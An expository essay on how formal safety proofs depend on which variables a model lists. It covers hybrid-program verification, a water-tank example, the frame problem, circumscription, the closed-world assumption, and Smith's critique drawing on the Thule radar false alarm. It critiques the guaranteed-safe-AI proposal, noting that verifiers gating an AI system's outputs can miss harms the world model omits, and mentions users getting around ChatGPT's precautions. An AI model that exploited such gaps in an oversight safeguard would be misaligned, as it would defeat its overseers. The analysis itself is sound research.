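# Omitted Variables, the Frame Problem and Closed-World Assumptions in Formal Safety Models

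## What a formal safety model lists and what its proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers intend. Testing tries a finite number of situations, but a proof can cover every situation, even if there are infinitely many, because it applies to a mathematical description of the system. This description lists the quantities its author has chosen to represent and the ways they can change. If the list omits something that matters to safety, the proof can still be valid, but its conclusion may be false of the real system. This problem of omitted variables has roots in two older ideas from logic, the frame problem (how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect) and the closed-world assumption (the rule that anything not stated or derivable counts as false). It has become more pressing since researchers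 began to propose proofs as a safeguard against powerful AI systems.

### The parts of a formal safety model

A formal safety model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, used to prove a safety property. Its listed variables are the quantities or facts it has symbols for. A state gives each listed variable a value, and a transition rule defines which states may follow each state. The specification formally states, in terms of the listed variables, what must or must not happen. The verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether every behaviour the model allows meets the specification.

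*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) defines states, programs and safety claims exactly for machines in which software decides in steps while physical motion runs on continuously. A state is a function that assigns a real number to each variable. The meaning of a program α is the set of pairs of states (ω, ν) such that running α from ω can end in ν. Safety claims take the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. A program may have many possible runs because Platzer's programs allow nondeterminism, meaning that any of several outcomes may occur, with no probabilities attached. An author can use nondeterminism to represent ignorance, for instance about what the driver of the car in front will do. Engineers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, on ground robots, railway systems and ACAS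 X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

In one of Platzer's small examples, the claim is that a bouncing ball starting at height H never rises above H. As first written, the claim is false. The model has symbols for the ball's velocity, gravity and the damping of each bounce, but the claim restricts only the starting height, so it also has to hold for a ball thrown upward. Platzer repairs it by adding that the starting velocity is zero, that gravity pulls downward and that the bounce loses no speed. No verifier could have accepted the faulty version, because it covers every starting velocity. But the model has no symbol for a draught of air under the ball, so the repaired claim is provable whether or not there is a draught.

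### A tank that cannot overflow

Consider a water tank whose level must not exceed 100. A controller reads the level once per step. Below a reading of 90 it may add up to 5 units; at 90 or above it closes the inlet and drains 3. The model has a symbol L for the level, takes the reading to be the same number, and has this transition rule for the next level L′:

- if L < 90, then L′ = L + u, where u is any number from 0 to 5;
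- if L ≥ 90, then L′ = L − 3.

If the tank starts below 90, it always stays below 95. The proof is by induction. L is below 95 at the start. Suppose L is below 95 at some step. If L is below 90, the controller adds at most 5, so L is below 95 at the next step. If L is between 90 and 95, the controller drains 3, so L is below 92 at the next step. L therefore stays below 95, and the specification holds with 5 units to spare.

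That argument is beyond doubt, but it is only about L. To conclude that a real tank will not overflow, an engineer also needs the premise that the transition rule allows every change in the real water level. That premise is about pipes and valves, so algebra on L cannot establish it. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, says that verification by model checking, a standard automatic method, is "only as good as the model of the system".

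The premise is hard to establish for real plants. In *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) judged a working water-treatment testbed too complicated to model by hand. They instead learned probabilistic models from one long log of its operation and used a second for testing. Learning removes the need to write the rules by hand, but the model can then include only variables that can be derived from the log. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a program that learns the rules of small puzzle-like environments by acting in them, then proves consequences of those rules in Lean, a proof checker. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the learned rules, but only further interaction can test the rules themselves. That test is unusually easy in the puzzles because they give immediate, visible feedback. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial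 Intelligence Era* finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging whether a model of an open physical environment is fit for safety-critical use.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its third criterion

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed putting the same apparatus around advanced AI systems. They object that current testing can miss dangerous behaviour. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Instead of relying on testing alone, the paper proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. No output of the AI system takes effect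 until the verifier has approved it.

The world model does the same job as L and its transition rule in the tank example, but the lists are much longer. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues would include the car's other components, the people and objects around it and how they behave, the layout of the road, the time of day, the weather, and human preferences. They need such a model because "nobody comes to harm" concerns what happens after the system produces its output. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between the system's inputs and outputs, such as whether a sorting program returns a sorted list.

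ARIA, a British government research funder which the paper lists as Dalrymple's affiliation, funds related work. Its programme began with assurance for the control of physical systems, and ARIA (2025) announced that it would widen to software and hardware verification. In May 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* updated the programme's thesis to concentrate on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe system. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. The world model should include every effect "relevant to the safety specification" that the AI system or its surroundings might come to have, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. An over-approximating model allows at least every behaviour the real system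 can show, and usually more.

This third criterion is a completeness condition, and a proof inside the model cannot check it. In the paper's formal appendix, the world model m is a function that takes a world state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The set of possible world states is given at the outset. The verifier's verdict can depend only on its two inputs, m and the policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions). If two buildings have identical tanks but one also has an old pipe coming in behind the wall, an engineer who has never heard of the pipe writes the same model for both. The verifier then returns the same verdict for both, and one tank overflows. The appendix has no counterpart of the third criterion. Stating one would require comparing m with something outside the definition.

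A verifier might be able to check the model against a more detailed one. At the ambitious end of their programme, Dalrymple and colleagues hope for world models with proofs that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Such a proof would catch a drain rate that contradicts the laws of fluid flow, but it only relates one model to another. The laws of physics don't determine whether there is a pipe behind the wall. If nobody enters the pipe into the detailed model, both models omit it, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

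Dalrymple and colleagues also write that the world model need not be a "complete" model of the world, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. The two statements are compatible. The model can leave out the tank's colour, for example. But an author who omits something as irrelevant is relying on a belief about what can change the level, and the engineer's belief was wrong because they did not know about the pipe.

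### Four kinds of error

Models fail in several ways, and only some of them lie beyond a verifier's help.

The mildest failure is a wrong number. Suppose the tank's inlet passes 6 units a step but the model has 5. The model already includes the inlet rate, so the author can replace its value with a range and prove the claim again. At a rate of 6, the level stays below 96. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) takes this approach with another tank, which loses 2 inches of water a second with the pump off and gains 1 with it on. The paper adds an error term scaled by 0.1 to each rate.

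An author may also know that a quantity exists without knowing its value. The tank proof already handles one such quantity, u, because it holds for every u between 0 and 5. Verifiers are most useful in such cases. *HyPLC* (2019) describes a tool that translates industrial controller code into Platzer's kind of program, with a two-tank water-treatment testbed as its test case. When the flow rates had no bounds, the analysis found cases in which a tank could overflow or run dry. The values in those cases showed how to repair the controller, by changing the conditions under which it switches its valves.

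A missing link is harder to detect. A model of two such tanks might have symbols for both levels and for the pump between them, but no rule that water leaving one tank arrives in the other. The model has every variable it needs, but its transition rule is false. A verifier would use the false rule without flagging an error. However, the model already includes both levels, so an engineer with records of them could see one rise as the other fell.

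An omitted variable is something in the world that affects safety but has no symbol in the model. Because it has no symbol, the modeler cannot widen its range or let it vary freely. Omitted variables come in two sorts, which call for different remedies.

Some omitted variables are hidden causes of listed ones, so a listed variable can change because of an influence that is not in the model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives structural fatigue and thermal deformation as examples of changes in a machine's surroundings that can undermine guarantees about its control.

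Some harms are not expressed by any listed variable. The model may predict every listed variable correctly while such a harm occurs, so better prediction does not help. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) makes a related criticism of the models that AI systems learn from data. These models can predict what comes next very well, yet they often leave out operational assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints.

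A variable is no longer omitted once someone adds a symbol for it to the model. The 2017 tank study does this for a sensor that fails to report a full tank, then notes that "one can find and add more uncertainties". Nothing in the model shows when to stop adding them.

### Three things missing from the tank

The tank has three omissions, and they behave quite differently.

Suppose first that a second inflow brings in 4 units a step. It is a hidden cause of the level. At 90 or above the controller drains 3 while 4 arrive, so the water climbs by 1 each step and eventually passes 100. (The drain can absorb a small enough inflow.)

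Or suppose that the level sensor reads 10 too low. At a true level of 99 the reading is 89, so the controller adds 5 and the level rises to 104. The offset is also a hidden cause, but it acts through the controller's decisions, without adding water itself. The model cannot represent it because L is both the amount of water in the tank and the number the controller compares with 90. The readings still follow the transition rule exactly and stay below 95, as the proof guarantees.

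A leak through the tank's base into groundwater lowers the level and makes an overflow less likely, so it does not threaten a specification that mentions only the level. If the tank holds something toxic, the proof remains true of the real tank while the contents poison a well. The third criterion of guaranteed safe AI does not require the model to include the leak, since contamination has no bearing on this specification. The fault lies in the specification, which omits contamination. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to describe the world finely enough to express the specifications "we are interested in", but this helps only if someone has thought to specify that the groundwater must stay clean.

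They also answer sceptics by pointing out that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, any of which could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is true of the drain rate, because the number 3 is written in the model and an inspector can dispute it. But the model never states that there is no second inlet. The rule L′ = L − 3 excludes another inflow only because of a convention about how to read such rules, which Platzer states explicitly for his own programs: "nothing changes unless the hybrid program indicates how".

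## The frame problem, the qualification problem and the closed-world assumption

Platzer's convention addresses a problem that arose when researchers first tried to make computers plan by proving theorems. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it will end up in conversation with the friend. The proof failed because their axioms for looking up and dialling did not entail that the person still had a telephone after consulting the book, or that the friend was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes added a premise that these facts still held, conceded that it was ad hoc, and named the general difficulty the frame problem.

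### Why a moved object does not keep its colour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a smaller example, with one axiom for each of two actions:

- after Paint(x, c), object x has colour c;
- after Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but the two axioms entail only that it is in the garden.

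In classical logic, a sentence follows from a set of axioms if it is true under every interpretation that makes all the axioms true. Under one such interpretation, A turns green when someone moves it. That interpretation is unintended, but it satisfies both axioms, so "A is blue" does not follow. The new position follows only because the move came last. If the painting had come last, only the colour would follow.

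The obvious repair is to write down what each action leaves alone. These additions are called frame axioms, and the example needs two:

- if x has colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards;
- if x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterwards.

The conclusion now follows, because painting makes A blue, the frame axiom for Move implies that A is still blue after the move, and the move puts A in the garden.

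The problem is the number of frame axioms. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. For example, Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, mention that using the phone or electing a new Prime Minister of Canada doesn't change an object's colour. They put the number of axioms at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F facts, since for each action a fact needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. With 100 actions and 200 facts, that makes about 40,000 axioms, and each new action adds up to 400 more.

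Frame axioms can also be wrong. If someone moves an object into a pot of paint, its colour changes. Adding that exception to the axioms for Move produces a contradiction, because the frame axiom still entails that the colour stays the same. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion that already followed. An author would therefore have to write every exception into the frame axiom in advance.

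### The law of inertia

McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested borrowing a convention from programming languages. When a program assigns a new value to one variable, the others keep theirs without the program having to state this. In logic, the convention becomes a default rule called the common sense law of inertia, which *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) gives as "Generally, things remain as they were".

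That short abstract shows how the rule could work. There are six blocks, three on a table and three on the floor, and the event moves block 4 from the floor to the table. Under the inertia axiom, every block that is not "abnormal" is in the same place before and after the event. The reasoner then assumes that as few blocks as possible are abnormal. Block 4 must be abnormal because it moved, but no other block has to be, so the reasoner concludes that the other five stayed where they were. One axiom and one instruction to minimise abnormality replace a separate statement for each block. If somebody later adds that block 2 fell off the table during the move, the reasoner can drop its conclusion about block 2 without contradiction.

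The law's predictions depend on the vocabulary. The 1985 text gives the example of a ball that rolls along a circular track until the track ends. If the language describes the ball as "moving in a circle", inertia predicts that it will keep circling. If the language describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed, inertia correctly predicts that it will leave the track in a straight line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a related point by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle at a time when his fridge is on. In a language with that word, switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The law of inertia is reasonable only for a well-chosen list of properties, which the author has to choose before the law can be useful.

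### The Yale shooting problem

Minimising abnormality works when a single event moves a single block. Hanks and McDermott (1986), two Yale researchers, showed in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* that it breaks down over a sequence of three events. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and shoots a person with it. Their axioms amount to this:

1. The person is alive at the start.
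2. After Load, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, Shoot leaves the person dead, and Shoot is abnormal with respect to the fact that the person is alive.
4. If a fact holds before an event, it still holds afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

No axiom makes waiting abnormal with respect to anything, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. To get that conclusion, Hanks and McDermott applied circumscription to abnormality. Circumscription is McCarthy's technique for assuming that the only things with a given property are those the axioms force to have it.

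At least one abnormality is unavoidable. The gun is loaded after the first event. If it is still loaded after the wait, the shot is abnormal with respect to being alive. If it is not, the wait is abnormal with respect to being loaded. This leaves two interpretations with one abnormality each. In the expected one, the person dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal. Circumscription yields only what holds in both interpretations, so all we can conclude about the outcome is that the person is alive or dead.

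Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other logics for default reasoning, one of them McDermott's own. They argued that people reason forward in time, assuming normality at each moment before they consider the next. Yoav Shoham had turned this idea into a criterion called chronological minimality, which prefers the interpretation whose abnormalities come as late as possible. Here, that is the interpretation in which the person dies.

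They had two reservations about the repair. One was that the criterion now determined the conclusions, and the logic only recorded a choice that someone had made on other grounds. The other was that chronological minimality would not always give a sensible answer. They remark that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. No axiom in their list would support that assumption, which is reasonable because a few years give plenty of time for something outside the list to happen to the gun.

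### Reiter's successor state axiom

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution supplies one axiom for each fact, which determines whether the fact holds after any action. The axiom can be derived in a few lines, and the solution needs no minimising.

Let F be a fact, s a situation, and do(a, s) the situation that results from carrying out action a in s. Write G⁺(a, s) for the condition under which a makes F true, and G⁻(a, s) for the condition under which a makes F false. If F is "the gun is loaded", then G⁺ is "a is Load" and G⁻ is "a is Unload". An author who has collected every known effect on F can state them in two axioms:

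(1) If G⁺(a, s), then F holds in do(a, s).

(2) If G⁻(a, s), then F does not hold in do(a, s).

These do not settle whether the gun is loaded after a wait, because Wait satisfies neither condition. Two more axioms run in the opposite direction, from a change back to its cause:

(3) If F does not hold in s but holds in do(a, s), then G⁺(a, s).

(4) If F holds in s but not in do(a, s), then G⁻(a, s).

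Together the four give the successor state axiom:

F holds in do(a, s) **if and only if** G⁺(a, s), or F holds in s and G⁻(a, s) is false.

To prove the "if" half, take the two cases on the right. If G⁺ is true, F holds afterwards by (1). If F held before and G⁻ is false, then F must still hold, because by (4) it could have stopped holding only if G⁻ were true. For the "only if" half, take a case in which F holds afterwards. If F did not hold before, (3) gives G⁺. If F did hold before, then G⁻ is false, since otherwise (2) would have made F false. (No action may satisfy G⁺ and G⁻ at once, or (1) and (2) would contradict each other.)

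For the Yale scenario the axioms come out like this:

- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is Load, or the gun was loaded before and the action is not Unload.
- The person is alive after an action if and only if the person was alive before, and it is false that the action was Shoot with the gun loaded.

Load makes the gun loaded. Wait is neither Load nor Unload, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person. Only an Unload action can now unload the gun, so there is no second interpretation in which it becomes unloaded on its own.

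Reiter's scheme has one successor state axiom per fact and one axiom per action stating when the action is possible. The domain with 100 actions and 200 facts therefore needs about 300 axioms, compared with 40,000 frame axioms. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that this solves only the representational side of the problem. A program still has to infer, after each action, that each unaffected fact persists, and he proposed a different kind of axiom to avoid this work.

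All of this depends on axioms (3) and (4). Axioms (1) and (2) state what Load and Unload do, so an author can write them by knowing about those two actions. For the gun, axiom (4) amounts to the claim that a loaded gun stops being loaded only if someone performs Unload, so the author also has to know that nothing else can unload it. If the magazine can fall out, the claim is false, and the person can survive even though the proof that they die is still valid. Brachman and Levesque make this assumption explicit. Their account of what counts as a solution begins by supposing that the person building the knowledge base "has written down all" the effect axioms.

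So Reiter's solution is itself a closure assumption about the causes of change. If the axiom omits a cause, it entails that the fact stays as it was when only that cause occurs. The tank's rule L′ = L − 3 excludes the second inflow in the same way.

### The rowboat and the telephone book

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, and the related qualification problem, as McCarthy calls it in *Circumscription*, concerns what an action needs in order to work. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A rule can list so many such conditions that it becomes too cumbersome to use, and a reader will still think of one that is missing.

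McCarthy and Hayes had described the same problem in 1969, using the example of telephoning a friend. The call may fail because the page with the friend's number is missing, someone has inked the number out, the telephone company printed it wrongly, the friend has fallen ill, or the whole system is out of order. We can easily exclude any one of these possibilities by adding a condition, but there will always be others.

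Effect axioms can therefore omit conditions that an action needs to succeed, even when the list of causes is complete. Under Axiom 3 of the Yale scenario, every shot from a loaded gun kills the person, although a real shot can miss. In the tank model, the controller always drains 3 units when the reading is 90 or above, which assumes that the valve is not stuck, the outlet is not blocked, and nothing else prevents draining. A missing qualification makes the model wrong about what the controller itself can do. This is arguably more dangerous than a missing outside influence, because the safety argument relies on the controller's action.

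A third difficulty, the ramification problem, is how to state an action's indirect effects without listing them one by one. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too, but axioms that mention only the cup's new position will leave the spoon in the cupboard.

### Circumscription and the missing bridge

McCarthy addressed the qualification problem by replacing the endless specific conditions with one general condition, such as that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Circumscription formalizes this conjecture.

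Take a collection of facts A that mentions a property P. To circumscribe P in A is to add, for every candidate property Φ, the following:

if A remains true with Φ in place of P, and everything that has Φ has P, then everything that has P has Φ.

Circumscribing a property P assumes that no smaller property satisfies the same facts, so P covers as little as it can. In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. The property Φ(x), meaning "x is A, B or C", also satisfies these facts, and everything that has Φ is a block. It follows that every block is A, B or C. If the facts also include that D is a block, Φ no longer satisfies them and the conclusion no longer follows. Circumscription is therefore nonmonotonic, since adding a fact can remove a conclusion.

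His larger example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries there. The standard formal treatment describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so 331 is the start and 000 is the goal. Eleven crossings lead from one to the other.

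McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. If bridges are excluded, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Logically, each objection is fair. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but its words are consistent with one, so the three-number description does not follow from them.

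Circumscription rules out the bridge and the helicopter because the facts do not imply that either exists. Applied carelessly, it would also rule out the oars. McCarthy avoids this by treating "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that may or may not exist. Minimising such things leaves the boat usable without any mention of oars. He also rejects the reply that a bridge is merely improbable, because people settle on the ordinary reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they have listed the possibilities to which they could attach probabilities.

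He writes that the technique works like a rule of inference for someone solving a puzzle, but in life it is only "a rule of conjecture". If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat has a leak, the new facts contradict nothing in the puzzle, but the three-number description no longer fits. A person on a real river bank would treat the absence of a bridge as a guess and would look upstream. A formal safety model describes a real system, but the verifier treats anything the model omits as absent.

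### Reiter's closed-world assumption

Reiter had identified the general form of this guess in 1978, in work on databases. A database normally holds only positive facts. An airline's timetable, for example, lists the flights that exist and omits the far larger number that do not. To get any negative answer from it, a reader needs the closed-world assumption that any statement neither in the database nor derivable from it is false.

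A small database for a plant with two tanks shows how it works.

| Pipe | Feeds |
|---|---|
| A | Tank 1 |
| B | Tank 2 |
| C | Tank 2 |

The table has no row in which pipe C feeds Tank 1, so under the closed-world assumption, pipe C does not feed Tank 1. Three pipes and two tanks allow six possible facts about which pipe feeds which tank. The table lists three, and the assumption makes the other three false. Under the open-world assumption, which many systems for sharing knowledge on the web adopt, whether pipe C feeds Tank 1 is unknown, because a missing row may just mean that nobody recorded the connection.

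To assess the risk of an overflow, the reader needs to know whether A is the only pipe that feeds Tank 1. Concluding that it is requires ruling out B and C, and also assuming that A, B and C are all the pipes there are. McCarthy describes a version of circumscription for this second step, which conjectures that "the 'known' entities are all there are". The assumption excludes the old pipe behind the wall, which has no name in the database and therefore not even an empty row that might prompt an inspector to look for it.

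The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose a surveyor finds a pipe D and reports that it feeds Tank 1 or Tank 2, but cannot tell which. The database now entails "P or Q", where P is "D feeds Tank 1" and Q is "D feeds Tank 2". It entails neither P nor Q on its own, so the assumption adds both "not P" and "not Q", which together contradict "P or Q". In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier working from this database could prove both that Tank 1 overflows and that it never does.

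This contradiction cannot arise if the database contains only plain facts and rules with a single positive conclusion. Such statements are called Horn clauses, and they cover ordinary tables. For other databases, one repair is circumscription, which gives a consistent but strong result. From "A is a block or B is a block", McCarthy derives that either A is the only block or B is. The same reasoning applied to the surveyor's report excludes a pipe that feeds both tanks, although the surveyor did not exclude it. Jack Minker's 1982 version of the closed-world assumption negates a fact only if it is false in every minimal interpretation. P is true in one minimal interpretation and Q in the other, so Minker's rule negates neither, and the pipe may still feed both tanks.

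Logic programming languages build in the closed-world assumption. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, gives a short Prolog program that checks whether a container is sterile. It calls a container sterile if it fails to find a living bacterium in it. The program's facts place two bacteria in each of two containers, and only one container is hot, which kills the bacteria inside. The program reports that the hot container is sterile and the other is not. McCarthy objects that the program has to go through the bacteria one at a time. A safety engineer would object that it would also call a third, unexamined container sterile, because its facts include no bacteria there.

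Open-world reasoning would never make that mistake, since it would classify an unexamined container as unknown. But it rarely supports a proof of safety. If any number of unrecorded pipes may feed Tank 1, nothing follows about its level. Some database researchers take a middle course and treat a database as open except for the parts that someone has declared complete. For example, someone might declare that a table lists every pipe that enters the pump room. This is still an assumption, but an engineer can check it by going to the pump room.

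### Closing the list in program verification

The frame problem arises in program verification whenever one piece of code calls another. Suppose a procedure Drain lowers a tank's recorded level by 3, and its contract specifies only that change. The contract doesn't mention the alarm threshold, so a verifier cannot use it to prove that the threshold stays at 90, even if the caller relies on that. Verification languages such as Dafny solve this with a modifies clause, which lists everything the procedure may change. The verifier can then assume that everything else stays the same.

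The closure in a modifies clause is much better supported than Reiter's axioms (3) and (4). The verifier rejects Drain if any instruction in its body writes to something outside the clause. The program text is a complete list of what the program does, so a machine can check the "only if" that an author of axioms about guns has to assume.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for programs that manipulate computer memory, builds the closure into a rule of proof. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that if P is true before the command C runs, then C causes no memory error and Q is true after it finishes. Write P ∗ R for the claim that P and R are true of separate parts of memory. The frame rule is:

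from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs in R. For instance, take a command that changes the contents of memory cell x from 3 to 4. A proof about x alone extends at once to a memory in which a separate cell y contains 7, and the 7 is still there afterwards. The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} is provable only if C keeps to the memory that P describes, apart from memory it newly allocates.

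The frame rule is powerful because R can be anything, including a description of memory that whoever wrote the proof about C had never heard of. The proof therefore needs no list of the things that C leaves alone. But the rule limits only what C does to the unmentioned parts of memory, and places no limit on what anything other than C does to x. If a network card writes directly into cell x while C is running, the proof no longer applies to that machine. Later versions of the logic handle several programs running at once, but each of them has to be part of the proof.

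TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying systems, is stricter about variables that the author has listed. A TLA+ specification describes a step by a formula that relates the old values of variables to their new values, which are written with a prime. If the formula for a draining step is level′ = level − 3, and the specification also has a variable called valve, then valve′ can take any value, because the formula does not mention it. To keep the valve as it was, the author has to add UNCHANGED valve, which abbreviates valve′ = valve. If the author forgets, the TLA+ model checker stops with an error because the step does not fix the next value of valve.

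In Platzer's programs, by contrast, an unmentioned variable keeps its value. TLA+ makes a careless author's mistake visible, but it requires the author to write out the frame conditions by hand. The two conventions have the same effect when a variable has no symbol in the model. A TLA+ specification lets the rest of the universe change in any way, so the old pipe may fill or empty. But the formula level′ = level − 3 still fixes the next level completely, so the water in the pipe cannot reach the tank in the model.

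### Where the list comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", which seems right for McCarthy and Hayes's purpose. A few hundred axioms can replace tens of thousands, and they give the conclusions people expect when the list of facts and causes is fixed. Critics cited in the encyclopedia point out that these successes came in small worlds, like chess, where someone knew the relevant facts in advance. Fodor takes this objection to its extreme, claiming that anything at all might turn out to be relevant.

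McCarthy made much the same point about even the most exact scientific theories. In gravitational astronomy, he observes, a textbook's informal introduction states that a body's shape and chemical composition are irrelevant, and that only its mass, position and velocity matter. This statement is the astronomer's closure assumption, and it appears in the introduction because the equations have no symbols to express it. It can also be hard to know what to include. McCarthy mentions a proposal that periodic mass extinctions result from a companion star of the sun that disturbs a distant cloud of comets each time it passes. If the proposal were true, anyone who calculated the danger from comets without that star would be using the right laws but leaving out a relevant body.

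McCarthy went on to claim that every context, however general, has unstated presuppositions. His example is Boyle's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its pressure. The law holds only at a constant temperature, but a reasoning system that has just the law has no symbol for temperature and so cannot state this condition. Someone has to discover the condition by observing gases at different temperatures, and the law must then be replaced by a more general one that includes temperature as a variable.

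## The view that a proof is silent about whatever the model omits

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, was concerned with systems in which a missing variable can be dangerous to discover. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), addressed to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, he asked whether people could sleep more easily if computer scientists proved the programs in automatic missile-launch systems correct. The US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification over the previous decade. Smith answered no, because a proof covers the relation between a program and a model, and he thought that systems commonly fail because the model differs from the world.

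### The moon over Thule

His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

The fullest account of the event is a declassified Air Force history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement for the system called for it to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The Air Force had therefore considered echoes from things other than missiles, but Ray's summary of its list does not include the moon. Thule began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moonrise triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at the command centre in Colorado.

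The accounts disagree about why nobody retaliated. Smith credits common sense, since the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader was in New York. Ray attributes it to the lack of impact predictions, which the system was also supposed to produce. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways and the engineer Brainerd Holmes, woken from sleep, working out the cause over the telephone. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some versions describe calm and others a sense of panic. Ray, who worked from Air Force records, is probably the best guide to what the command centre did, although an official historian had little reason to dwell on panic. Smith's argument depends only on the cause of the alarm, and all four accounts agree on that.

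Ray also writes that after engineers kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, electrical interference set off alarms. An investigation traced it to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. After the engineers fixed that, satellites and their fragments caused more alarms, which took another modification in July 1961. The Air Force had written its requirement within weeks of the first satellite launch. Each time, the engineers learned of an omission only when it set off the alarm, and correcting it did not prevent the next one from doing the same.

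### What Smith thinks a proof relates

The 1960 system had no proof of correctness, but Smith argues that one would not have helped. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, and both are written in terms of the same model. Smith thinks computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

One of his examples doesn't involve the physical world. Someone specifies a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. They write the program, prove that it meets the specification, try it on 14, and get 1 and 14. If they rule out 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets the new specification. The proofs are sound, but the person wanted something that neither specification expresses.

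Smith thinks every model has to leave things out, because nobody could reason about everything at once. A model for giving drugs might include the patient's weight and ignore their taste in music, but the drug goes into the whole patient. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal can miss a bicycle, which has too little iron, and Smith once saw lights change while a slow tractor was still halfway across. Simulation does not solve this problem, because the simulator is built from the same kind of model. Smith wrote in 1985 that there was no theory of how models relate to the world.

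He also imagines a contract requiring a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. Nobody would think to add that it mustn't fling projectiles when the door opens. If a customer puts a running toaster inside, the refrigerator violates the temperature clause even though nothing is wrong with it. This is another example of the qualification problem.

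Smith thinks proofs have some use. Trying to prove a program correct forces its author to state the model explicitly, and many bugs come from being vague about the model. He calls a proof "at best added insurance" on top of experience with the system in use.

That concession matters for his own example. Suppose the designers at Thule had tried to prove that alarm level five occurs only when missiles are in flight. If their model allowed echoes from any source, the verifier would have rejected the claim with a counterexample containing an echo and no missile. To get a proof, they would have had to add the premise that every echo not from a meteor or the atmosphere comes from a missile, and a reviewer who read that premise might well have thought of the moon. If their model had instead allowed echoes only from missiles, meteors and the atmosphere, the proof would have gone through without any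 such prompt. Whether a proof would have exposed the problem therefore depends on how open the model was to begin with, so Smith's claim that there is no reason to think it would have is a little too strong.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, which would apply even if the model of the surroundings were perfect. The idea he attacked dated back forty years, to when Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, as McCarthy (1989) recalls in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. In *Program verification* (1988), Fetzer argued that this idea rests on an equivocation between algorithms and programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so theorems about it can be proved, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, and no theorem establishes what a physical thing will do.

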